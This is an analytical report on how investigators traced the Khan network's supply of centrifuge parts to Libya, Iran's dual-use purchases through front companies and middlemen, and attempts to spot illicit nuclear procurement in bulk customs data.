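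The fullest official account of one part of this trade is the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). It relies heavily on what B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, told the police. Tahir met Khan in the 1980s while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. President Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, called Tahir the network's chief financial officer and money launderer. The police also had a reputation to protect, and they argued at length that Malaysia and its companies had broken no rules.

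According to the police, Tahir first planned to have components made in Turkey, then changed his mind and approached Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE). SCOPE, a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services company, had a factory of about 30 people in Shah Alam. Tahir offered it a single order worth about 13 million ringgit. The staff believed they were making oil and gas parts for a customer in Dubai.

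Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to run the work. Tinner's father, Friedrich, had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s, and the family helped import British and French machine tools for the factory. Urs took back each drawing when the staff had finished with it, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also erased the copies on SCOPE's computers. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

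SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar, a German metal company. The police said that these grades, 6061 and 6082, were not controlled, so the purchase raised no concern. They did not mention that in June 2002 Bikar also invoiced Tinner for tubes of 7075 aluminium, the alloy in the Iraqi tubes of 2001, to make rotors for an older type of centrifuge. Such tubes are on dual-use control lists and usually need a licence, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). The institute obtained hundreds of Bikar's papers in 2004, after the network had collapsed, and was struck by how openly the buyers and suppliers had written to each other.

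SCOPE machined the aluminium into 14 types of component, according to its own records, and sent them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The buyer in the shipping papers was Aryash Trading Company. The police also found a delivery note from August 2002 addressed to a different Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries. Tinner had redirected those goods to a third firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory.

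The last consignment was relabelled "used machinery" in Dubai and transferred to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to a press account reproduced in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. The ship passed through the Suez Canal and made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October 2003. The authorities there removed five containers, which the manifest described as full of used machine parts.

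The police listed more than 25,000 components of nine types from the containers, including 2,208 centrifuge casings. If each machine needs one casing, that was enough for a little over a fifth of Libya's order. SCOPE cut two casings from each aluminium tube, and the tube dimensions on one of Bikar's delivery notes imply that this batch alone used about 90 tonnes of metal. Tinner had been careful with the drawings, but the parts were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them.

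### Where the papers ended

On 10 November 2003, officers from the CIA and MI6, the American and British foreign intelligence services, visited the head of Malaysia's Special Branch and told him about Khan, Tahir, SCOPE and the seized boxes. This visit led to the Malaysian investigation, so the police started with what the two agencies had told them and looked for documents to confirm it.

Even then, the police found delivery notes and packing lists only for the trading companies in Dubai, and no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya. They concluded that only Tahir and Tinner had known about the onward shipment to Libya. An official who had read every Malaysian record of these sales in 2003 would have seen a small engineering firm exporting aluminium parts to a trader in a busy port.

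The parts themselves might not have helped that official. The police showed photographs of them to Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and its nuclear research institute, but the experts could not confirm that the components were for a centrifuge. The board replied that it could not identify the device without most of the assembly, and that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components".

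This answer suited a government that wanted to show that SCOPE had been deceived. The experts were also working from photographs, in a country without a centrifuge programme, and a specialist from an enrichment company might have done better. But the parts were hard to identify, because the containers held casings, flanges and spacers but no rotors or motors, which are easier to recognise. In the Heathrow capacitor case, the manufacturer had understood the specification and called the authorities, but SCOPE normally made parts for cars and oil equipment, and its staff had little chance to work out what Tinner's drawings were for.

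### What the intelligence services knew

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret reporting for ministers, had only scattered clues about Khan's sales during the 1990s. In April 2000 it noted evidence linking him to supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By September it was reporting that the network was expanding to mass-produce components. In March 2002 it concluded that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai. By then intelligence also showed that he had set up production in Malaysia. The first of SCOPE's four consignments left nine months later.

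The two governments therefore had warning before there was much to seize, but they held back because they wanted to identify Khan's other customers. The delay allowed components to reach Libya. The cargo on the BBC China was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory, according to RUSI, and the IAEA found that L-2 components had been arriving in Libya in large quantities since December 2002.

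Officials have revealed only part of how they knew. Bush said intelligence officers had followed the network's transactions, recorded its members' conversations, "penetrated their operations" and watched the parts move from Malaysia to Dubai and onto the ship. The press account on OODA Loop adds that the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory itself, and that satellites tracked the cargo after it left Malaysia in August. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003) says the discovery that the freighter was carrying the parts came in late September. Both can be right if the agencies were following the cargo before they knew which ship would take it to Libya.

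Urs Tinner was one of the CIA's sources, but it is disputed when he started. According to some reports, he was working for the agency as early as 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors put the start of the formal relationship in 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security looked for clues in Bikar's faxes, which show that in March 2002 Tinner was having SCOPE complain about the quality of some Russian tubes. This suggests that he wanted the centrifuge parts to work, and is reasonable evidence that he had not yet begun the sabotage he later claimed. It doesn't rule out an earlier link with the CIA, because an informer would also have had to look like a conscientious engineer. If the Swiss date is correct, the British reports on Malaysia in 2002 must have come from somebody else, or from Tinner before he formally worked for the agency.

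Former CIA officer James Lawler describes another of the agency's methods in NDTV's *Why Mad Dog CIA Spy Nicknamed Ex-Pak Nuclear Scientist Merchant of Death*. He says he set up companies abroad that pretended to sell nuclear technology but delivered goods the CIA had altered to hinder the buyers' programmes. Outsiders cannot easily check his account because the work was secret.

By one account that RUSI repeats, the authorities at Taranto gave the captain a list of container numbers to unload, so they did not need to search the cargo. The seizure gave Britain and the United States physical proof that they could show to others without revealing all their informers. Libya was already discussing its weapons programmes with the two governments, which confronted its officials with the evidence. On 19 December 2003 Libya publicly gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

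Pakistan was also under pressure. The journalist Gordon Corera said in a 2006 talk at the Carnegie Council that a few months before Libya's announcement, CIA director George Tenet had gone to President Pervez Musharraf's hotel room in New York with details of Khan's activities. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

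Good sources inside the network did not tell the agencies everything. RUSI repeats a story from Tenet's memoirs in which the CIA told the Libyans it believed Khan had charged them $100 million. The Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

### The container that reached Libya

The authorities at Taranto left at least one container of centrifuge components on the BBC China. It reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme, and the Libyans reported it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) mentions this in a footnote.

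An expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation told Reuters that workers in Turkey had assembled these components and that the network had shipped them through Dubai, according to Business Recorder (2004). That may explain the mistake, because the intelligence agencies had followed the Malaysian parts from the factory, whereas the Turkish goods came from a different branch of the network. If the agencies had no informer in that branch, they would have had to rely on the ship's papers alone.

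Tahir similarly told the Malaysian police that a Turkish supplier's aluminium castings and dynamo had been on the same ship and that nobody had stopped them. He said that two weeks after the seizure he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from another Turkish supplier through Dubai, and that these also reached Libya. The police used his claims to cast doubt on the whole operation against the ship. A simpler explanation for the missed shipments is that the agencies could stop only those they knew about.

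Other equipment never arrived. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (August 2004) reported that the agency was still looking for a consignment of equipment for handling uranium hexafluoride. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog, quoted a Los Angeles Times report that the search for missing Libyan equipment had led to dead ends. Investigators feared that members of the network had sold it to another customer. As with Iraq's maraging steel, investigators could establish that the goods were missing but not where they had gone.

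### How Libya's history changed

Libya gave inspectors prompt access to its nuclear sites and let them question senior staff. The inspectors found the L-2 components still in their boxes. Libya had installed some older centrifuges at a site called Al Hashan, then moved them in April 2002 for security reasons. No one could have found either location from the Malaysian papers.

Libya's account of its past dealings with the network was less reliable. In December 2003 it gave the IAEA a four-page history in which it said it had decided in 1995 to pursue centrifuges with the network's help. Tahir remembered Libya first approaching Khan in 1997. In early 2007 other members of the network told the IAEA that the contacts had begun earlier. When the inspectors asked again, Libya acknowledged that a senior official had met Khan in January 1984.

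Khan had offered to sell centrifuge technology at that first meeting, but Libya decided it lacked the people and industry to use it. Further talks between 1989 and 1991 led to a deal for an earlier type of centrifuge, and Libya received some drawings and components in January 1991. Libya said the 1992 UN embargo then prevented it from carrying out the agreement, and much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

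Libya could produce few documents about these years and blamed repeated reorganisations for the loss. The IAEA instead compared what members of the network said with shipping papers and manufacturers' letters. The agency also had statements from Iranian scientists, who had seen the equipment in Dubai and taken some of it for their own programme. It concluded that Libya's new account was "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has no credible evidence against a statement but too little information to confirm it.

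Crail emphasises in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not suggest Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability. But they show how much a reconstruction can miss. The IAEA had the wrong starting date for more than three years, even though Libya was cooperating, the inspectors could visit its sites, and the network's leaders had been exposed.

The network delivered about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride to Libya in 2000 and 2001. The IAEA traced the cylinders' route but could not confirm where the uranium came from. The impurities in the gas matched none in its databases. Libya also bought small quantities of other uranium compounds in 2002. Most of the bottles were labelled as non-nuclear chemicals, and laboratory tests identified their actual contents.

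### Did trade controls catch the network?

British intelligence had been following the supply of equipment to Libya since 2000, and without that work nobody would have known which ship to divert. International cooperation also mattered, because the United States needed help from the German government and the shipping company to divert the BBC China. Soon after the seizure, American officials gave some of the credit to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a months-old agreement among governments to help each other search suspicious cargo. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* quotes one who said that the operation demonstrated the initiative's value.

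None of these accounts describes a licensing officer or customs inspector raising the alarm between Singapore and Taranto. Most of the aluminium needed no licence, and Malaysian law did not control the finished components. In Dubai, a false description was enough to get them onto the ship. David Albright, the nuclear analyst who studied Iraq's purchases, described the container that got through as a "failure of export controls", according to Dawn's *West missed N-shipment for Libya from Turkey* (2004).

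A better argument for the controls is that they made the network's work harder. If the network could have ordered complete centrifuge parts from experienced European firms, it would have had little reason to train a Malaysian oil-equipment factory to make them. It had to find metal that wasn't on the control lists, import machine tools and pay people in several countries to keep the purpose secret. But making the parts in Malaysia also moved much of the paperwork away from the governments that knew most about centrifuges. By 2003 the Malaysian authorities held the records of SCOPE's exports, but they had no law against the sale and no experts who could recognise the parts.

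Commercial records did help the intelligence services. By 2002 their reports listed banks and shipping companies that the network used. The services had already identified Khan's associates, so they knew whose transactions to follow, which is much easier than picking those transactions out of all the trade passing through Dubai. The IAEA, which later set up a unit to study nuclear procurement, got its shipping and payment documents only after Libya had confessed.

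## How were Iran's dual-use purchases traced?

Iran bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network in 1987, as Arms Control Wonk (2014) recounts, but had to find its own suppliers for most of the equipment. Unlike Iraq and Libya, it never gave inspectors anything close to a full account of its purchases, so foreign governments and researchers had to work from intercepted messages, licence files and court evidence. Iran disputed much of what they concluded.

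### The telexes

Before email, companies placed many international orders by telex, a network of printing machines that each had its own number. In the early 1990s, Western intelligence agencies intercepted telexes between buyers in Tehran and foreign suppliers, according to Israel Defense's *Unmasking Iran's "Research Institute"*. The Institute for Science and International Security later obtained about 1,600 messages, mostly from 1990 to 1993. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2012), in *The Physics Research Center and Iran's Parallel Military Nuclear Program*, argued that the real buyer was a military body called the Physics Research Center. Iran set it up in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, with the stated purpose of preparing for nuclear attacks and accidents, according to Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*.

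Many of the orders were in the name of Sharif University of Technology. They included vacuum equipment, ring-shaped magnets, a machine for balancing rotating parts and 45 cylinders of fluorine. A centrifuge programme needs all of these, though a university could want any of them, since physics students use vacuum pumps and engineers balance shafts. The programme combines fluorine with uranium to make the gas it enriches, balances the rotors so they don't shake apart, uses magnets in the bearings and spins the rotors in a vacuum to reduce drag. In Iraq's case, by contrast, American analysts looked in 2001 for orders like these to go with the country's aluminium tubes and did not find them.

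The combination is suspicious only if one buyer wanted all the items. A large technical university might order them all in the same year for unrelated departments. The case against Iran therefore depends heavily on small details in the telexes that suggest who was behind the orders.

The most useful detail was the telex number, because some requests in the university's name carried the Physics Research Center's number. Albright and Brannan found in *The Physics Research Center Telexes* that orders started with the university's purchasing department, but that the centre and its head, Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, appeared when payment was due. In one case, when a European supplier could not get its money from the Frankfurt branch of Iran's Bank Sepah, the branch sent its questions to the centre's telex number, not the university's.

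In *Telexes*, Albright and Brannan followed one order through these numbers. On 5 April 1991 a German company sent the university's number a quotation for several thousand kilograms of ceramic balls, which chemical plants use to spread liquids over a large surface. The quotation listed the recipient of the goods as Kala Naft, a purchasing company for Iran's oil industry. Eleven days later the supplier wrote to the centre's number about the letter of credit, in reply to a message whose reference code matched the centre's Department 4. The institute associates that department with uranium conversion. The centre may have used Kala Naft's name without involving the company, since an oil firm buying ceramic balls would not seem unusual. The weak point is the link to uranium conversion, because the institute seems to have inferred the department's work partly from what it ordered.

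The university also provided end-user statements. In 1991 its head, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed a letter assuring a European supplier that the goods were for teaching and student research. Shahmoradi handled the purchases. By 2012 Salehi was Iran's foreign minister, and a spokesman for Iran's UN mission denied that he had ever been involved in anything illicit, according to a Reuters story in Israel Hayom. A telex about another enquiry to the same European supplier suggests that the university did not always hide the purpose of its purchases. It refers to a request from the university for "components for nuclear research and uranium enrichment", and the supplier declined to quote a price because it feared breaking export laws.

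Governments noticed the pattern while Iran was still buying. By late 1992 an American official had described "a suspicious procurement pattern" to The Washington Post, and a television documentary in April 1993 described several of the orders. The centre then used the university's name less. The publicity probably made some purchases harder, but it also showed the buyers which cover had failed. The telexes did not lead anyone to an enrichment plant. According to the Washington Post story reproduced in Little Green Footballs' *Formerly Secret Telexes Offer Window Into Iran's Nuclear Deceit*, the programme stayed hidden for another ten years after the fluorine order.

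### Iran's explanation

The IAEA had its own records of the centre's purchases, and in 2004 it began asking Iran about them. Iran answered in detail in 2007 and 2008. It said Shahmoradi had been a professor at Sharif University, and several departments had asked him to help buy equipment. According to Iran, the physics department wanted the vacuum equipment for experiments with thin coatings and the magnets to demonstrate electromagnetic induction. Iran said the fluorine was for research on whether plastic containers could withstand chemicals, and the balancing machine was for mechanical engineers.

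In *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (2014), the American journalist Porter argues that this explanation refutes the case. He points out that Iran supported its answers with funding requests, internal letters, shipping documents and the instruction manuals for the experiments. IAEA inspectors also found the balancing machine in the mechanical engineering department. In his view, analysts saw a military telex number next to a list of dual-use items and jumped to the wrong conclusion.

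The balancing machine is his best evidence, although the inspectors saw it more than a decade after the order and could not know where it had been since then. The IAEA's February 2008 report also supports him, because in it the agency described the questions about Shahmoradi's purchases as "no longer outstanding at this stage". But according to Iran Watch, the agency said that year that it still needed to understand the centre's role in the nuclear programme better.

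Iran's account doesn't fit some purchases well. The centre bought American equipment for measuring radioactivity in people's bodies, and the supplier was told it was for the university. In 2004 investigators traced equipment from this purchase to the centre's headquarters at Lavisan-Shian. Albright and colleagues accept that some goods may have gone to the university, but they think the centre or its sponsors received most of what was bought. Given the payment messages and the equipment at Lavisan-Shian, the university was probably a front for at least part of the buying.

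The centre's use of the goods is less certain. Albright and colleagues believe that it was running a parallel military programme covering much of the work from uranium mining to enrichment, but they acknowledge that the telexes show no extensive effort to design a weapon. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) cites information that weapons-related activities began in the centre's departments in the late 1980s, and it concludes that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating such work. But the agency found no sign of an undeclared programme for producing nuclear material beyond what Iran had belatedly admitted. Iran denied ever having a coordinated weapons programme.

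According to the assessment, the IAEA also had information that Iran later bought goods through companies with no direct link to its atomic energy organisation or defence ministry, which hid the final user. Iran said sanctions had made it hard for the atomic energy organisation to buy what it needed. It confirmed that it had asked about a particular high-speed camera, a type of equipment that can record explosive tests, but said the camera was for conventional purposes and that it never bought one. It denied that a company named by the agency had tried to obtain high-speed switches. The agency knew of no attempts to buy weapons-related items after 2007, though it had received no new information on the subject since 2011.

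### Pressure transducers through Shanghai

A pressure transducer turns gas pressure into an electrical signal. Centrifuge plants use these devices to monitor the gas in their pipes. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, makes transducers that exporters may send to China only with a licence and may not send to Iran at all.

Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, sent U.S. goods to Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods* reports that he sent 1,185 of them. *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*, from ICE, the immigration and customs agency that led the investigation, gives "nearly 2,000". The prosecutors' figure is probably safer.

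The scheme worked because the shipments to Shanghai were licensed. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, MKS employees created shell companies to pose as the end users, and the Commerce Department granted licences for sales to these companies. Cheng admitted in his plea to the Department of Justice that he inspected the transducers when they reached Shanghai's free trade zone and removed their serial numbers before sending them on. He moved 185 to Iran this way in 2009.

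American licensing officials therefore had records of the exports to China, but they listed the wrong customers. The officials also could not rely on the supplier's local staff to raise the alarm, as the maker of the Heathrow capacitors had, because the sales manager at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary, Qiang Hu, was himself supplying false information about end users. He pleaded guilty to using it to deliver more than $6.5 million worth of transducers to unauthorised customers, who may not all have been Iranian.

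Removing the serial numbers protected everyone in the chain, because an inspector who found a transducer in an Iranian plant could then identify the maker and perhaps the model, but not the sale. Identifying the maker still helped prosecutors, who pointed to published photographs of Iran's president touring the Natanz enrichment plant, which by then had been publicly known for years. MKS transducers were visible on the centrifuge equipment, so the photographs linked the product to the plant, but not to a particular shipment.

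It is not clear what first led investigators to Cheng. They worked with the FBI and the Commerce Department, and prosecutors obtained an indictment in 2013, four years after the first 185 transducers were shipped. British authorities arrested Cheng in February 2014 and sent him to the United States that December. The case also revealed that he had sold his Iranian partner, Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, thousands of other controlled goods, including vacuum valves, titanium sheets and tubes, and electronic switches, according to the Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016).

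Cheng was sentenced to nine years in prison in January 2016, which ICE described as the longest American sentence for export violations. Ten days earlier, the United States had dropped the charges against Jamili as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran. *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* questions what other middlemen would learn from this, and they may have concluded that buying for Iran was safer than selling to it.

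### Valves for the Arak reactor

Iran said the heavy water reactor it was building near Arak was for research and medical isotopes. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop construction because such a reactor can also produce plutonium for weapons. Between 2007 and 2011, an Iranian company called MITEC sought 1,767 valves for the reactor, and 1,163 arrived. The full order was worth $7.7 million and would probably have equipped the entire reactor, according to King's College London's *Illicit procurement of German and Indian valves for Iran's Arak heavy water reactor* (2015).

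The middleman was Hossein Tanideh, an Iranian who told German businessmen that he managed a refinery. The story was plausible because refineries use a lot of valves. But some of the valves were harder to explain, because they met a standard for equipment in nuclear power stations or had metal bellows to prevent leaks, which are common in valves for nuclear use.

Three suppliers were involved. An Indian firm, apparently Bell-o-seal, made 856 valves for nuclear use after hearing that its customer was in Turkey. A wholesaler in the German city of Halle was to provide 655 ordinary industrial valves, of which 51 reached Iran. Kianzad Kazemi, a second-year apprentice at the wholesaler, was responsible for some of its business with Iran, and he and his father were working for Tanideh. The third supplier was MIT-Weimar, another German firm. Subtracting the other two suppliers' valves from either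 the number ordered or the number delivered leaves 256 for MIT-Weimar, so the totals are at least consistent. The German court case concerned only 92 valves. King's College London suggests that prosecutors may have limited the charges to what they could most easily prove.

The US State Department told Germany in April 2009 that MITEC was trying to buy valves from MIT-Weimar, and raised the matter again in September. In December German officials replied that they had found no evidence of a pending export. MIT-Weimar's first shipment left for Iran through Turkey in October 2010, 18 months after the first warning. When German authorities asked the manufacturers about their customers, Tanideh supplied details of front companies in other countries.

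Germany's export office licensed some of the valves. King's College London dates the licence to 8 September 2011, after all the shipments it describes, so either the date is wrong or the licence covered further goods. The Wisconsin Project's *German Authorities Sentence Four Men for Supplying Iran with Valves* confirms that the office approved exports to Tanideh despite the American warnings. It is unclear whether the Indian valves needed a licence and, if they did, whether India granted one.

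Foreign intelligence had thus identified the buyer, the product and one of the sellers well before the first delivery. German officials seem to have looked for a contract with the Iranian companies named in the warning, found none, and stopped too early. They might have found more by searching for unusual orders from Turkey or Azerbaijan, but they would have had to suspect those destinations first.

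Kuentzel attended the trial, which opened in Hamburg in July 2013, and described the charges in *Startling Revelations From an Iranian Smuggling Case in Hamburg* (2013). That November the court convicted four men. The apprentice's father received four years, MIT-Weimar's owner three, the apprentice two years and nine months, and a fourth man a suspended sentence. Turkish police had arrested Tanideh in January, but Turkey did not hand him over to Germany. In Berlin, a second German case over valves for Arak broke down after 15 sessions. The Jerusalem Post (2017) reported that the judges considered the criminal penalties unconstitutional and referred the question to a higher court.

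### What the UN recorded

The Security Council created a panel of experts in 2010 to investigate breaches of its sanctions on Iran. The totals for the Arak valves come from its 2013 report. The panel also examined a shipment of phosphor bronze wire mesh that South Korean authorities had stopped at Seoul's international airport on its way from China to Turkey. Heavy-water producers use this mesh in distillation columns. The panel linked the shipment to an Iranian company, Pentane Chemistry, and judged it a breach of sanctions. According to the US State Department, Tanideh was the company's vice president.

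Together, the two cases showed that buyers of very different goods belonged to the same network. A customs officer looking only at valves or only at mesh would have missed the connection. Demand for mesh continued after the seizure. The State Department reported that by March 2012 Pentane was manufacturing it in Iran, so there would be no more import papers for finished mesh.

The panel's work ended when the 2015 nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief and created a procurement channel through which suppliers could seek UN approval to sell Iran nuclear-related and dual-use goods. *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 2)* (DeLozier and Henderson, 2018) reports that the channel had received only 37 requests by June 2018, most of them from Germany. Most requests were for goods that seemed to be going to car makers, oil and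 gas companies, hospitals, drug manufacturers or builders. Only one or two concerned Iran's declared nuclear programme. Britain blocked one request, which would have let Kazakhstan sell Iran 950 tons of uranium concentrate over three years.

DeLozier and Henderson found the small number of requests suspicious, because even routine maintenance should have required more parts. They acknowledged that the programme had shrunk and that some supplies for Arak and the Fordow enrichment site were exempt. Many Western companies and banks also avoided Iran for fear of American penalties, which would have reduced requests even without smuggling, so the count alone is weak evidence of it.

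The seizures are stronger evidence. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that between May 2016 and December 2017 it had stopped four shipments containing goods that should have gone through the channel. The goods included tungsten, which has uses in missiles and can stand in for uranium in tests of weapon designs. A week later the United States reported unapproved transfers of carbon fibre and an aluminium alloy, both of which can be used in centrifuges or missiles. None of this proves that the goods were for a nuclear weapon, and the UN report did not identify the countries that supplied them.

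Iran had several reasons to keep buying outside the legal route. A request had to state what the goods were for, so Iran could not use that route for work it did not want to declare. The supplier had the duty to apply, and if something went wrong Iran could say it had assumed the supplier had permission. A supplier who believed the customer was in Dubai or Turkey would see no reason to apply. Iran could also order goods that fell just short of the technical thresholds.

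The Emirates waited almost two years to report the first seizure. DeLozier and Henderson take this as a sign that Emirati authorities were watching the supply route, as British and American intelligence had watched Khan's. Slow paperwork or diplomatic caution could also explain the delay. Either way, published seizures include only the cases that governments chose to disclose.

Iran's illicit buying continued after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In September 2021, German police searched 11 locations and arrested a German-Iranian man on suspicion of shipping equipment worth €1.1 million for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The buyer's company was already on an EU blacklist, according to The Algemeiner's *Germany Arrests Man for Shipping Equipment for Iran's Nuclear Program* (2021).

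UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the deal. The older bans on nuclear-related sales replaced the channel's approvals. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so Russian and Chinese authorities are unlikely to report such sales to the UN. Court records will take time to provide the missing information. The transducer indictment came four years after the first known shipments, and the German valve verdict came three years after the first valves were shipped. If future cases take as long, a purchase Iran made in 2026 would reach court in about 2029 or 2030.

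## Can bulk trade data reveal nuclear procurement?

Investigators of Iraq's, Libya's and Iran's nuclear purchases usually learned of a company from an informer, an intercepted message or a worried supplier, and then looked for its records. Since the mid-2000s, analysts have also tried to find suspicious purchases without a tip by searching millions of customs entries for unusual transactions. These searches have identified some companies that the US government later restricted, but the published results do not show how many illicit purchases they missed.

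### The IAEA's trade analysts

In November 2004, after Libya's disclosures had exposed Khan's suppliers, the IAEA created a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit. Its task was to gather everything the agency learned about procurement networks, keep it for future cases and look for unidentified networks. Tarvainen, then head of the unit, wrote in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that the agency had seen weak signs of Libya's programme before the disclosures but had not known whether they mattered.

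Governments' formal declarations to the IAEA covered little of this trade. Countries with an additional protocol, which extends the agency's basic inspection agreements, declare their exports of specialised nuclear equipment, but declare imports only if the agency asks. The protocol's equipment list dates from the mid-1990s and leaves out dual-use items, as Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues note in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards*. A government hiding a centrifuge plant will also not declare what it buys for the plant.

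In 2006 the IAEA therefore began an outreach programme to learn what companies knew. By the end of 2007 it had approached about 20 governments, and several had started to report refused exports and enquiries that their companies had received but not filled. They provided this information voluntarily and in confidence. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer cannot simply try another country, but in 2009 the IAEA did not regularly receive these notices. Its staff had proposed that the agency's Board ask every member state for such information, but the committee considering the idea adopted no recommendation.

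Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how one analyst, Malin Ardhammar, compares a government's declarations with trade databases. Analysts regularly monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts, and look at dual-use goods such as lasers, carbon fibre and pressure transducers case by case. Ardhammar checks whether the quantities, dates, places and company names agree. The UN's trade database contains only national totals, so she has to get the company names from other sources. If something doesn't match, the IAEA can send inspectors or ask the government to explain. The mismatch may be innocent, since two customs services can easily record the same goods under different codes.

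### Searching by product and price

An analyst who wants to know which countries are importing pressure transducers must first find the right HS code. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a tool for this called The Big Table. It connects the control lists, the technical handbooks and the HS, according to *Understanding nuclear trade* by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini. Experts made some of the connections by hand, and the software derives others by chaining existing links together. For example, the EU's control list has these transducers as item 2B230, which experts had linked to HS code 9026.20. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists the same transducers as item 3.A.7. Once the tool has matched the two entries, it can also link 3.A.7 to 9026.20. According to Godsey and Lincy, the tool is available to the IAEA and to EU licensing and customs authorities, but not to the public.

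Because code 9026.20 also covers tyre gauges, Versino and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by price. Controlled transducers cost around $1,000 each, more than most ordinary gauges and less than the most sophisticated instruments. Dividing the value of each entry by its quantity gives an average price. Versino and colleagues did this for two years of monthly exports to an unnamed country and kept only the entries between $800 and $1,200. The remaining entries were not necessarily transducers, but there were far fewer to follow up.

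The imaginary shipment from Ohio, 200 gauges worth $240,000, would just pass this filter at $1,200 each, assuming the analyst has a record of the individual shipment. If American firms also sold the Emirates 9,800 ordinary gauges at $20 each that month, the average price in the national totals would be about $44, and the filter would discard the entry. Versino and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best on single transactions or small quantities.

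Better tables would help only to a limited extent. In *Rating Correlations Between Customs Codes and Export Control Lists*, produced for Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Chatelus and Heine (2016) rated a sample of the links in the EU's table. They traced the table's limitations to the different purposes of customs codes and export control lists, which editing the table cannot change.

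### From known buyers to unknown ones

C4ADS (the Center for Advanced Defense Studies), an American research group, searched by company instead. *Trick of the Trade* (Margolin, 2020) describes its search of more than four million Pakistani shipment records. The analysts began with 55 companies that the US or Japanese government had already listed for supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. They found 955 foreign firms that had sent goods to these companies, including 33 that had supplied at least two of the 55. They examined the other Pakistani customers of those 33 firms and judged 46 to be at high risk of buying for the nuclear programme.

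The last step required judgement, because a large instrument maker could sell to two listed companies and hundreds of innocent ones, and about a fifth of the 33 suppliers were in the United States, Germany or Italy. The analysts therefore also considered what each customer bought, where it was and who owned it. A summary of the study that C4ADS published with a partner organisation in 2021 labels all 3,080 companies in the wider trading network "new entities of concern". That is misleading, because most had only traded with a supplier that also served a listed company.

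One of the 33 suppliers was Sunton Tech, a Hong Kong electronics dealer that no government had listed. It had supplied at least seven companies on the US Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American goods. It had also sent at least ten shipments to Innovative Equipment, a Pakistani firm that gave the same address as an organisation a German court had linked in 1993 to buying for Khan's laboratory. Although no single shipment would have looked remarkable, the customers' names and addresses raised suspicion, and researchers knew some of these only because of an old prosecution.

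Margolin acknowledges that the method misses goods smuggled across a border without a customs entry. It is also much less likely to expose an entirely unknown programme, because it needs known buyers to start from. The public cannot see export licences, so the analysts could seldom show that a sale was illegal. They often could not even confirm that the goods were controlled, because the descriptions were too vague.

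India has few listed companies, so C4ADS began its research there with more than 40,000 public tenders. These often named the plant the goods were for, which customs records rarely do. For example, seven Indian companies had contracts to supply the Rare Materials Plant, which enriches uranium outside IAEA inspection. The tenders connected sellers to a particular facility, though outsiders already knew about it. The companies' import records could not show which of their foreign purchases went there.

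### The NTI and C4ADS pilot

All this took a lot of manual work. In a two-year pilot project with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, C4ADS tested how much of that work software could do. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports that screening shipments by product code did little to help discover new companies, because the codes were too broad.

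One useful model, a random forest, searched for shipments involving companies already on the lists. A random forest builds many decision trees from different samples of the data and combines their predictions. An ordinary name search can miss shipments because one company's name may appear in many forms. For example, "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." might become "Big Tech Electric". The model also used addresses, goods and trading partners, and it found up to twice as many of the listed companies' shipments as a conventional search. But it was poor at finding companies that were not on the lists.

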